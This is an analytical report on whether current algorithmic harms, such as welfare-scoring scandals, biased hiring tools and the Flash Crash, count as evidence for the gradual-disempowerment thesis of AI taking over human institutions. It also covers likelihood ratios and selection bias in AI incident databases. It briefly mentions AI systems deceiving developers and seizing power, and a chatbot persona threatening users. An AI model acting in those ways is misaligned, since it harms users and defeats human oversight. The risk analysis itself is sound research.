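# Pitfalls of treating present-day algorithmic harms as evidence of future disempowerment

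## Gradual loss of human control and the argument from present-day harms

Gradual disempowerment is a scenario in which a long run of ordinary improvements in artificial intelligence leaves humanity unable to steer its economy, culture and states, with no particular day on which control changes hands. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gave the idea its standard form: incremental progress in AI could end people's influence over the large systems they live in, without any sudden takeover. This report calls that claim the thesis.

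Most work on catastrophic AI risk concerns more abrupt events. Either someone deliberately uses AI for a cyberattack or to make a new bioweapon, or an AI system whose goals differ from its developers' suddenly tries to seize power, perhaps after a period of deception. The gradual scenario requires neither. Companies, ministries and households replace people with AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, and those that resist fall behind the rest. On this account, the outcome could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its designers intended.

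The idea is older than the paper. In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow loss of human influence in which humanity goes out "with a whimper". Eisenpress (2024) explained the scenario to general readers in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk. The page opens with a chart of the 2010 Flash Crash, when shares in some prominent companies fell to as little as one cent, partly because trading algorithms went wrong.

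The chart is a small example of a common practice. Writers who want to make the thesis vivid or credible cite something that has already happened, such as a welfare algorithm that accused innocent people, a biased hiring tool, or a social media feed. Such damage is usually called algorithmic harm, which means any damage to people caused at least partly by an automated system's output or an institution's use of that output. Many of these cases are real and some are terrible. They still may not be evidence for the thesis, and the thesis could be true even if they are not, since people can offer bad evidence for a true claim.

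### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims, and the later ones lean on the earlier ones.

"Gradual Disempowerment" first claims that the large systems people take part in, such as governments and markets, are currently "fairly aligned", meaning that they broadly encourage and produce what people want. The outcomes of these systems shape everyone's future, and the paper says their alignment is not automatic. A footnote adds that the paper does not argue that the systems are just or that they fully satisfy human preferences.

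Claim two is that two kinds of control keep the systems serving people's interests. Explicit control is what people do on purpose to influence a system, like voting or choosing what to buy. Implicit control comes from the systems' need for human labor and thought. A government that depends on taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has to keep enough of them healthy, educated and willing. A company depends on staff who can quit, work slowly or refuse an order. Implicit control works even if nobody intends it, and Kulveit and colleagues think people underrate it because no one has ever seen a society without it.

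The argument depends on claim three. If the systems come to rely less on human labor and thought, people lose some implicit control and some explicit control. The loss of implicit control is almost true by definition, but the loss of explicit control needs a further argument. A state that lives mainly off taxes on AI profits has little incentive to keep its citizens represented, so they may keep the legal right to vote while the state has less reason to honor the vote. People similarly lose influence through their purchases, because without wages they have less to spend and firms have less reason to care what they would have bought.

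The fourth claim is that where markets or states already reward outcomes that hurt people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did. For example, a platform that earns money from attention, regardless of how it affects users, would earn more with better software.

Claim five is that the economy, the state and culture depend on one another, so voters using the state, or a cultural backlash, can't be relied on to correct an economy that drifts away from human interests. Firms that profit from replacing people have an incentive to spend some of that profit on influencing policy and public opinion, and success there brings them more profit to spend. States might also gain new power over what their citizens read and believe during the same period, which would make it harder for those citizens to organize.

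Claim six is that if the systems drift far enough, and do so together, humans end up disempowered, which Kulveit and colleagues define as "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In the extreme case, people could no longer feed or protect themselves. The researchers count that as an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's potential that could include extinction.

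Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people stay well off, possibly better off than today, but their share of influence over events shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure even basic needs. A population living comfortably on transfers from an automated economy it cannot redirect would be relatively disempowered. Whether it would also become absolutely disempowered is a separate question, which depends on what happens when people with no leverage need land, energy or food that something else could use more profitably.

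A natural objection is that societies have gone badly wrong before and recovered. Kulveit and colleagues accept this history, but fear that AI would remove a condition that made recovery possible. Regimes have seized property, revoked rights and organized genocide, sometimes within a few years of seeming stable. Yet every one of those regimes still needed people to run it, which left people some influence over it and meant that it eventually collapsed if it could not meet their basic needs. If AI ended that dependence on people, past recoveries would be a poor guide to whether societies could recover again.

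### What the paper takes from the present

Of the six claims, the first two describe the world as it is, and the other four are mostly about what would follow if people became less necessary. The argument therefore rests much more on incentives than on incidents. The paper cites few present-day cases and, where it discusses the present, tends to play it down. It grants that individual humans still guide most economic activity. It mentions "Sydney", the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that in early 2023 threatened some users and declared its love to a reporter, and describes the harm as small.

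This restraint fits the logic of the thesis. If nobody has ever seen a society without implicit control, a present-day case can at most be an early stage of that condition, and anyone who calls it one has to argue for that. Present-day harms also fit some of the six claims better than others. An addictive feed fits claim four quite well, since it shows a system that already rewards a bad outcome and software that is good at earning the reward. It has much less to do with claim three, because a feed can make its users miserable without replacing anyone in the roles that give people leverage. The argument depends mainly on claim three, and the natural evidence for it would be measurements of how much the economy, culture and the state still need people. Kulveit and colleagues call for work on estimating the degree of disempowerment, which suggests that they did not regard a collection of incidents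 as a substitute.

The thesis has since reached a wider audience. A version of the paper appeared at ICML, a major machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. *Gradual disempowerment*, from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, presents the problem as potentially very important, while reporting disagreement about how serious it is and how it relates to other worries about AI. In October 2026 the thesis reached the general press with CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, whose headline adds that the scenario "may be the hardest to stop". The reporter, Shaun Raviv, quotes a researcher who calls it "a civilization-scale problem". Raviv opens with the stream of new digital assistants from Meta, Google and OpenAI. That is a sensible way to start a news story, but it means that many people will first meet a conditional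 argument about the future alongside current products, and will reasonably wonder whether the disempowerment it describes is already visible in them.

### Two essays that read the present differently

Two essays posted on online forums in 2026 give different answers. Both writers accept most of what Kulveit and colleagues argue and think the present already contains something important, but they disagree about what it is.

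One essay describes today's world as a "mild preview" of disempowerment. The writer cites people addicted to chatbots, the enormous share of wealth that the richest own, states with automated surveillance and military drones, and the recommendation algorithms and AI accounts that shape social media. Later, the essay uses biased hiring algorithms as an example of standardized decision-making done badly. The writer acknowledges that things may not be that bad yet in most places, that the framework rests largely on intuition, and that nobody has tested it in detail against earlier social transitions, but still sees the trend as pointing toward disempowerment.

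The essay counts as disempowerment any loss of causal influence by humans, or by values that humans endorse, over decisions and systems. This covers one person's loss of agency and one person forcing their will on another, as well as humanity's loss of the ability to steer. Under a definition that wide, someone who can't put a chatbot down is already an instance of disempowerment. But claim six in the original paper is about humanity's command of resources and outcomes. Moving from the individual case to that claim takes an argument, and it's easy to miss that the essay doesn't give one because both are called disempowerment.

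The other writer thinks the decline began before AI. The target is claim one. If the public's capacity to understand its situation was already falling, and institutions were already bad at correcting themselves, then "fairly aligned" is the wrong starting point, and AI will take root in ground that is already poor. The evidence comes from American education, media and government:

- Between 2017 and 2023 the share of US adults in the lowest band of an international literacy assessment rose from 19% to 28%.
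- In 1987 the federal communications regulator dropped the Fairness Doctrine, which had required broadcasters to air contrasting views on public issues, and Congress loosened the limits on media ownership in 1996.
- The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that when a majority of citizens disagrees with economic elites or organized interests, the majority generally loses.

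These facts are stronger evidence than a list of unsettling products, but what they show together is debatable. A literacy score is a rough measure of a society's ability to notice that something is going wrong, as the writer partly concedes. The three trends could also have unrelated causes.

The two readings also conflict, which neither writer discusses. Gilens and Page's data stop in 2002, long before language models could have affected policy. If ordinary citizens had so little influence then, their lack of influence now is weak evidence that AI is taking it away. A more persuasive account of earlier decline therefore weakens the case for treating today's troubles as a preview of AI-driven decline, until someone separates what AI has added from what was there before. Kulveit and colleagues' argument partly survives this criticism, since it only requires that there be some alignment left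 to lose. But it matters how much is left. Even in a healthy democracy, a majority that wants a particular company to switch off a particular data center cannot reliably make that happen, and certainly not quickly.

A more tentative version of the inference appears in *I started with a workplace question*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its writer had been studying workplace patterns, came across gradual disempowerment on a course about AI strategy, and began to wonder whether the patterns "might represent early, small-scale signs of a much larger problem". This is a reasonable hypothesis, but "might represent" is compatible with nearly any pattern, so a reader needs to know what would have to be true for these patterns to be early signs of the larger problem.

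### The argument in numbered steps

None of these writers spells out how a present-day case is supposed to bear on the thesis. Written out in full, the inference looks something like this:

1. The case happened as told.
2. The case is typical of what happens when institutions or people use such systems.
3. The mechanism behind the case would carry over to more capable AI.
4. The case was a loss of collective control and not only a harm. Collective control is the ability of people together, through markets, votes, courts, work and protest, to change what large systems do.

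Therefore, the case supports the thesis.

Suppose a welfare office uses software to score benefit claims for fraud, and thousands of honest families receive demands for money they don't owe. Premise 1 requires that the software contributed in the way reported, and at roughly the reported scale. Premise 2 requires that other offices with similar software tend to have similar problems. Premise 3 requires that whatever went wrong, whether a crude score or a rule that put the burden of proof on the families, would persist or get worse with AI that could run the whole office. Premise 4 requires that the families and their fellow citizens became less able to change what the welfare system does, which the families' suffering alone doesn't establish.

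The same test applies to the softer examples. There is little doubt that some people are hooked on chatbots, so premise 1 is easy to establish. The other three premises are harder, because they require knowing how common this dependence is among users, whether it deepens as the systems improve, and how dependence in private life would leave the public unable to act together.

The conclusion is deliberately weak. How strongly a case supports the thesis depends on how much more probable the case would be if the thesis were true than if it were false. If a premise fails, the case loses most of its value as evidence, but the thesis remains about as plausible as before because it never depended on that case. Not every argument needs all four premises. One well-documented example is enough to show that a certain kind of failure is possible, so an argument for that claim alone can omit premise 2.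 But the thesis is about where whole societies would end up, and showing that a failure is possible does little to establish it.

The inference commonly goes wrong in four ways, which threaten different premises. The selection of vivid cases affects premises 1 and 2, because it influences both how accurately people retell a case and which cases they hear about. Premise 2 also lacks support without a base rate, which is how often something happens among all the occasions on which it could have happened. A story alone doesn't provide one. Premise 3 may fail when a writer treats a narrow tool, built for one task such as scoring claims or ranking posts, as a general agent, a system that pursues goals across many steps and kinds of task and so could replace a person in a role. Premise 4 fails when someone uses the total damage in a case as a measure of lost control.

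## When a present-day case counts as evidence

People cite present-day cases for at least four purposes. A case can serve as an illustration, which makes an idea vivid; an existence proof, which shows that something can happen; a precedent, which shows how institutions respond when it does; or evidence, which changes how probable the thesis is. A case may serve one purpose well and another badly, so asking whether a scandal is "relevant" to gradual disempowerment isn't much use without specifying the purpose.

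The Flash Crash, whose chart opens the Future of Life Institute's page, is an excellent illustration because the plunge in prices hardly needs a caption. It is also reasonable evidence for the modest claim that automated systems dealing with one another can quickly produce a result none of their owners wanted. As a precedent for losing control, though, it favors the skeptics, because people took some control back afterward. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat it as an example of successful regulation, since it led to new curbs on trading such as circuit breakers, which halt a market automatically.

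Precedents also conflict. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the self-driving car company Cruise deployed its cars aggressively, lost its license and fell behind the more cautious Waymo. They concede that with social media, market forces were arguably not enough and regulators were slow to act, partly because it is much harder to show that a feed caused a harm than that a car did. A writer can therefore get a reassuring or a gloomy precedent by choosing the industry. The relevant precedent depends on which industry a given use of AI resembles, and no single case can settle that.

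Two academic debates use the same cases but have little to do with whether those cases are evidence of future disempowerment. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that the field should include all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, so that people who study biased software and people who study catastrophic risk would count as colleagues. That may well be right, but two harms can belong to the same field without one being evidence of the other, just as medicine covers both broken legs and malaria. The other debate is about whether talk of existential risk distracts from harms like misinformation and bias. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct this complaint and find some of its causal steps poorly supported. For instance, critics blame such talk for hype and investment, which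 the success of ChatGPT explains more simply. Settling this debate would not change how strong a biased hiring tool is as evidence.

### The ordinary-technology view

To judge whether a case supports the thesis, we need to know what the world would look like if the thesis were false. Narayanan and Kapoor describe such a world in detail in setting out the ordinary-technology view. They expect AI to be transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, but also to spread slowly, stay under the control of people and institutions, and do familiar kinds of harm.

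The process is slow because it has several steps. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organizations and laws change to make the most of them. A sudden improvement in the methods doesn't remove the delays in the later steps. Electric power took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures, because factory owners gained little until they redesigned their factories around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but this use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

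Failures slow adoption further. A sepsis prediction tool from the health-software company Epic looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the test data partly gave away the answer. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the tool to explain why complex AI spreads slowly where mistakes are dangerous. That is a reason to doubt the disempowerment thesis, though a reader could easily count the case as an algorithmic harm that supports it.

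Narayanan and Kapoor still worry about the next few decades. The harms they list include entrenched discrimination, massive job losses in particular occupations, worse working conditions, rising inequality, concentrated power, polluted information, democratic backsliding and mass surveillance. They think such risks are "unlikely to be existential, but are still extremely serious". Most of the examples in the forum essay that called today's world a "mild preview" of disempowerment fall under this list, including surveillance, concentrated wealth, distorted social media and biased hiring. The essay's military drones don't, but only because Narayanan and Kapoor left military AI out of their analysis.

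The views differ mainly on the effects of competition. Kulveit and colleagues expect organizations that resist replacing people to lose out to those that don't. Narayanan and Kapoor expect market forces to keep people in control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. They predict that a growing share of human work will consist of directing and supervising AI systems. They concede that requiring a person to approve every decision tends to lead to rubber-stamping or to losing out to a less safe competitor, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues fear. Narayanan and Kapoor trust lighter methods, such as audits, monitoring and automatic shutoffs.

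Narayanan and Kapoor have since been more explicit about what could overturn their view. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) reduces it to the causal claim that a long chain of events separates more capable AI from its social effects, which gives people many points at which to intervene. They acknowledge there that they might be wrong altogether, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, meaning that AI automates the research that produces better AI. In his ICML keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that sort. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), the pair separate their argument about jobs, which rests on slow adoption, from their argument about misuse, because an attacker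 doesn't have to wait for an organization to adapt. They add that they don't expect the transition to be smooth by default. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that existing institutions need serious reform, and announce a research organization that will measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, among other things. A welfare scandal is compatible with all of these positions.

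### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio measures how well an observation separates two hypotheses. It is the probability of the observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if a rival is true. A ratio of 1 means that the observation doesn't help to choose between them, and the further the ratio is from 1, the stronger the evidence. To revise a belief, turn its probability into odds and multiply:

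odds afterward = odds beforehand × likelihood ratio

The figures in this example are invented. Because the arithmetic needs a forecast, the thesis here is that gradual disempowerment will happen unless people change course, not merely that it could. The example also assumes that the ordinary-technology view is the only alternative. Someone who gives the thesis a 20% chance has odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. Then news breaks that a welfare algorithm has accused thousands of innocent families. Such a scandal was 95% likely under the thesis and 90% likely under the ordinary-technology view, so the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. Multiplying the odds by this ratio raises them to about 0.26, a probability of about 21%.

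| Invented observation | Probability under the thesis | Probability under the ordinary-technology view | Likelihood ratio | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A welfare-algorithm scandal | 95% | 90% | 1.06 | 21% |
| No such scandal anywhere | 5% | 10% | 0.5 | 11% |
| Ministries that automate most of their staff become harder for voters to redirect | 60% | 20% | 3 | 43% |

Even if the thesis is true, the finding about ministries is much less likely to turn up than the scandal, but it would be far stronger evidence. The scandal is weak evidence because nearly everyone expected it. With these figures, the absence of any such scandal would have been more informative than the scandal is.

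A scandal that ruins fifty thousand families is much worse than one that ruins fifty, but it favors the thesis only if a scandal of that size was more likely under the thesis than under the rival. A harm can also be surprising without favoring the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor note that "AI psychosis", a harm they connect with chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with their users, took most observers by surprise. If it had a 5% chance under both hypotheses, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the case favors neither.

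### Ten scandals of the same kind

Suppose that ten countries have a welfare scandal. Multiplying the odds by 1.06 for each one is valid only if the scandals are independent under each hypothesis, so that learning of one doesn't change how likely the next one is. The multiplication would raise the 20% to about 30%, and with a ratio of 3 instead of 1.06, it would produce near-certainty.

Scandals in welfare offices are unlikely to be independent. Agencies may buy from the same vendors, copy one another's anti-fraud programs and face similar pressure to cut costs, and reporters know where to look after the first exposé. After one scandal, supporters of either view should expect more. The second might be 98% likely under the thesis and 97% likely under its rival, a likelihood ratio of 1.01, and the tenth would add almost no evidence.

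Narayanan and Kapoor mention the worms that spread in the 2000s by targeting Microsoft Windows, which so many computers ran. Each infection was a real problem for the computer's owner, but counting each one as a separate discovery about software would have been a serious overcount. Something similar may be true of the software that institutions use to make decisions about people. Narayanan, Kapoor and their co-authors compiled about 50 uses of prediction in such decisions and found that most ran on decades-old statistical techniques, mainly regression. If one technique fails in the same way in ten places, the failures harm ten groups of people but are closer to one finding than to ten.

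Cases are stronger evidence together when they come from different countries, institutions and technologies, because fewer common causes could explain them all. The same is true of the cases skeptics cite. Two car companies that got into trouble under the same American regulators aren't two independent demonstrations that institutions can cope with AI.

### Cases older than the thesis

When Kulveit and colleagues published their paper in January 2025, the Flash Crash was nearly fifteen years old, and biased hiring tools and addictive feeds were already well known. Hardly anyone would propose an account of AI and society that contradicted such familiar facts. Their account was therefore likely to fit these cases whether or not it is true, so the fit is a weak test of it. Philosophers of science call a version of this difficulty the problem of old evidence.

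Old cases can still be evidence for the thesis if it explains them simply and the rival thesis needs special assumptions to explain them. The bigger danger is double counting. Someone who gives the thesis a 20% probability today has presumably heard of welfare scandals, so the 20% already reflects them. Raising that estimate after rereading about one of the scandals would count the same evidence twice.

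The ordinary-technology view has the same weakness, since Narayanan and Kapoor had written a book about AI's shortcomings before they listed the harms they expect. A prediction made before the result is known is a fairer test, and *AI as Normal Technology* contains a few. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. Another is that it will not outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If the prediction about persuasion clearly failed, that would damage the ordinary-technology view. It would also matter for the thesis, because a government or company with an AI that persuasive would have less to fear from voters or customers.

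### A conditional thesis

The thesis, as Kulveit and colleagues present it, depends on machines that can outcompete people in almost every role. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The forecast therefore combines two questions: whether AI will become able to replace people widely, and whether people would lose control if it did.

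A case may bear on only one of these. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the chance of such AI is 50% and the chance of disempowerment given such AI is 40%, which multiply to the 20% in the earlier example. A striking advance in robotics might raise the 50% to 75%, and so the overall chance to 30%, without providing any evidence of how states treat citizens they no longer need. A study of governments that live on oil revenue instead of taxes might change the 40% a good deal but not the 50%, since it doesn't involve AI. The welfare scandal has little bearing on the 50%, since a program that scores benefit claims badly doesn't suggest that AI can do the work of the whole office.

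This also explains why the best-known dispute about AI's future is only partly relevant. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) is a joint statement by Narayanan and Kapoor and the team behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid progress. The AI 2027 team expects AI to transform the world radically within a decade, with a sharp acceleration around the time that AI automates AI research. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) predicts that recursive self-improvement will begin within two to ten years and calls this the biggest disagreement with the ordinary-technology view. News that AI is automating AI research is therefore strong evidence against the ordinary-technology view. It also gives the thesis some support, because it makes AI that can replace people more likely. But a reader persuaded by this news might reasonably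 conclude that control will end suddenly, which is a different forecast from the thesis. The worked example left out this possibility because it allowed only two hypotheses.

### Whether the numbers mean anything

Many readers will object that nobody can honestly put a probability on a whole society's future. Narayanan and Kapoor argue against such figures in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). A forecaster can justify a probability from a class of similar past events, as car insurers do, or from a model that people have reason to trust, which is part of how astronomers estimate asteroid risk. They say neither exists for human extinction caused by AI, which leaves personal judgments that they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

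Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among experienced forecasters, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another. Track records wouldn't show whom to believe, either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. On one standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably which of them was better.

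They were writing about extinction and government policy, but the objection also applies to gradual disempowerment, which has no good class of similar past events. Social effects are also hard to foresee even a few years ahead. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI 2027 writers, published a forecast of what AI would be like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor judge its technical predictions "eerily accurate" and its social predictions wrong in their overall direction, which Kokotajlo conceded. The 20% in the worked example therefore has no authority.

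People with different starting probabilities can still rank the observations the same way, because the likelihood ratio doesn't depend on where they start. Someone who began at 1% would still be at about 1% after the welfare scandal and would reach 3% after the finding about ministries. Someone who began at 60% would go to 61% after the scandal and 82% after the finding. They could agree about which observation to look for while still disagreeing about the thesis.

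The ranking also doesn't need exact likelihoods, since rough ones are enough to put the scandal near the bottom. No probability can exceed 100%, so if a scandal was at least 80% likely under the ordinary-technology view, its ratio can't be higher than 1.25, however likely it is under the thesis. A ratio of 3 would require the scandal to have had at most a one-in-three chance under the ordinary-technology view, which is hard to maintain when Narayanan and Kapoor themselves expect AI to entrench discrimination and worsen inequality.

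Narayanan and Kapoor reason in much the same way. They don't attach probabilities to their view, but *AI as Normal Technology* offers predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, and they have since joined efforts to find indicators that would help decide between their view and that of AI 2027. Their guide also describes a case where people gave an observation too much weight. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, apparently in part because the model had disappointed people. They found this strange because they predict slow social effects even if AI keeps improving rapidly, so a single weak release or breakthrough shouldn't change how credible their view is.

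The ranking does require some agreement about what to expect under each view, which is hard to get. Narayanan and Kapoor report that the two camps disagree even about how fast people are adopting AI now, and that each seems to grow more certain as the data come in. Both can find support in the August 2024 survey, for example, because someone who expects rapid change can cite the 40% of adults and someone who doesn't can cite the few percent of working hours. Supporters of each view would do better to say, before the next survey comes out, which figure they care about and roughly what they expect it to be.

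## How vivid cases are selected

People can specify a survey figure before it is measured, but they usually choose cases after the events. By the time a scandal appears in an argument about disempowerment, someone has noticed the harm, a reporter has chosen to cover it, and the writer has remembered that story while forgetting many others. Each step favors some cases over others, which casts doubt on whether the case happened as told and whether it is typical, both of which the inference assumes.

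### Judging frequency by memory

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. *Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) named this shortcut the availability heuristic. Someone might estimate the local divorce rate by thinking of divorced acquaintances. The shortcut usually works because common things are generally easier to recall than rare ones. It misleads when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

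In one experiment, Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first letter of a word or as the third. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median guess was that first place is twice as common. K is actually about twice as common in third place. People can more easily search memory for words that start with K, like "kitchen", than for words with K in third place, like "bake". In a variant, paying people for accurate answers made no difference.

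These people had been reading words like "bake" all their lives, so inexperience can't explain the mistake. Someone who has dealt with automated systems for years could make a similar mistake when trying to think of ways AI has changed society. A story with a victim and a culprit comes to mind sooner than a hundred offices where new software changed little, or changed a lot without upsetting anyone. Skeptics are prone to the same bias, though they may recall embarrassing product failures instead.

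Incident databases, which are public collections of reported AI harms, keep cases from being forgotten, but they contain only what somebody noticed and wrote down.

### Six filters

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a failure must pass to reach a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. One of its examples is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalizes people who live in certain postcodes.

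The harm first has to be detectable. A rejected applicant sees only the rejection and can't know that someone with the same income a few streets away got the loan. Next, somebody has to attribute the harm to AI, which is hard because banks turned people down long before they had such models. Somebody then has to make a record that survives, and it has to reach someone willing to report it. The bank's staff have reasons to keep quiet, and no single applicant has the resources to investigate. If a local newspaper does run the story, the database still has to capture it, which is less likely if the article isn't in English. Finally, the story has to fall within the database's scope, and a slight bias across thousands of decisions doesn't look much like an incident. In Mengesha and colleagues' account, the bank eventually replaces the model without anyone having identified the pattern.

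When a chatbot in the United States gives a user a shocking reply, the incident easily becomes well known. The user takes a screenshot, there is no doubt that AI produced the words, the post goes viral, and the company issues a statement. Fatal crashes of self-driving cars also become well known easily, because a regulator investigates them. Cases of algorithmic bias that end up in court and harms that academics find through surveys are moderately likely to become well known.

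The six filters compound, so a failure that is a little over twice as likely as another to pass each one is about a hundred times as likely to reach the database. To see how a difference of that size affects the record, suppose that 100,000 AI failures occur in a year and 1% of them are dramatic.

| Type of failure (invented) | Number of failures | Chance of reaching the database | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
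| Dramatic | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| Undramatic | 99,000 | 0.5% | 495 |

Dramatic failures make up 1% of all failures but about half of the database's entries. Collecting more entries doesn't correct this imbalance, since ten times as many failures would produce ten times as many entries in the same proportions. The total number of entries is also misleading. If reporters became more interested in dull failures, so that 1% of them entered the database instead of 0.5%, the database would grow by half in a year even though nothing had become worse.

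### How the main databases are built

Each incident database also has its own way of selecting cases. The AI Incident Database relies on people to submit articles, which editors then check. Mengesha and colleagues report that it held 1,460 incidents, and that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of its 5,866 submissions. As far as its staff can tell, most contributors just send in what they happen to read. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which uses language models to sort clusters of news articles from a commercial service. The monitor listed 9,218 incidents, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could plausibly have led to harm.

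The monitor processes articles in four-day windows, so a follow-up story published weeks later can enter as a new event. It also picks up general articles about a trend. Its larger total therefore doesn't mean that it has found six times as many separate harms. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches for 2025 and 8 for 2024. After they removed duplicates and trend pieces, three individual cases remained for 2025 and one for 2024.

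Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, studied 962 entries in the AI Incident Database and warn that they are not a complete or representative set of AI harms. News outlets prefer surprising and controversial stories. Only a very small fraction of what they publish reaches the database, nearly all of it in English, and a handful of people have submitted hundreds of reports each. Seven of the entries concern police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. Richards and colleagues suspect that its prominence may partly reflect what a small team of editors chose to submit. The number of articles attached to an incident is also an unreliable measure of how much attention it received. One prolific submitter told the researchers that the search for more articles ends when new ones stop adding anything interesting or time runs out.

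Researchers who know that reporting is selective can still treat reported harms as a measure of what happened. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 of them from the OECD monitor. The paper lists reporting bias among the weaknesses of its data, and its abstract correctly refers to the harms "most prevalent in public reporting". But one of its research questions asks about the prevalence of harms "observed in practice", which such data can't establish. Fake nude images of classmates lead to police inquiries and furious parents, while a child who gradually stops learning to write without help leads to neither. A ranking based on news reports would therefore put the images first, however common the writing problem was.

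### Self-driving cars as a test

Nobody has the full list of harms, so it is usually impossible to measure how far a news-based record departs from reality. Self-driving cars in California are an exception, because state law requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its total autonomous miles each year. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, used these filings to check the AI Incident Database. One of the researchers, Sean McGregor, started that database, so the check did not come from a rival.

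Abraham and colleagues compared the database with the state's collision reports month by month from January 2019 to February 2025. (The paper counts this as 85 months, although the dates span 74.) The database never had more than 4 incidents in a month, while the state's collision reports reached 22. The correlation between the two was 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that they rise and fall in perfect proportion. Late news coverage doesn't explain the mismatch, because shifting one series against the other by up to six months raised the correlation to only 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

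They also sorted each month into one of six phases, borrowed from the way health agencies describe epidemics. The phases run from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The two records put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa expresses this as the share of the possible improvement over chance that the records achieved:

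kappa = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The database had no incidents for more than half of the months, although the state received at least one collision report every month.

Abraham and colleagues then looked for changepoints, the dates when the typical level of a series shifts. The collision reports had five. The database matched two of them, in February 2021 and November 2024, and missed those in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023. It also had a changepoint in October 2022 that the collision reports did not.

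The clearest example of the difference is Cruise, which lost its license because of its aggressive deployment. After one of its cars struck and dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, Cruise suspended operations, and its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, average incident levels for the industry were somewhat higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, because coverage had surged, though the increase wasn't statistically significant. Anyone following only the news would have had no hint that one of the two main fleets had stopped operating.

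From December 2020 to November 2024, the monthly number of incidents in the database was roughly flat, while the number per million miles fell by 0.023 a month from an average of 1.67. Abraham and colleagues suggest that growth in driving, rather than growing danger, accounts for the incidents people see. They may be right, but the p-value for the decline was 0.274, which means that if the true rate had been constant, a trend at least this strong would have appeared by chance about 27% of the time. The calculation also divides incidents that made the news, some of them outside California, by miles driven in California, so it measures news coverage per mile more than crashes per mile.

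The comparison is a little unfair, because the database was never meant to count Californian collisions. Some of the mismatch arises because its 75 entries on autonomous vehicles include other subjects, such as allegations that Tesla misrepresented its driver-assistance software and a navigation app that directed drivers toward wildfires. But a writer who cites the number of AI incidents is citing a similar mixture, and usually has no second record to check it against.

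Abraham and colleagues still see some use in the database. They think experts who read the individual reports can learn more from them than a statistical program can, and they show that the entries alone are enough to work out when Waymo and Cruise arrived in California and when Cruise left. But they did this with hindsight, and the resulting history of where companies deployed their cars is little evidence of how safe the cars were.

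### The contrast with deepfakes

In the same study, Abraham and colleagues found a much worse trend for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of people. They analyzed 296 incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They adjusted the monthly counts for public interest, measured by Google searches, and for the availability of the tools, measured by the number of users who had bookmarked eight deepfake programs on the code-sharing site GitHub. The adjusted count was low for five years, jumped in March 2022, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

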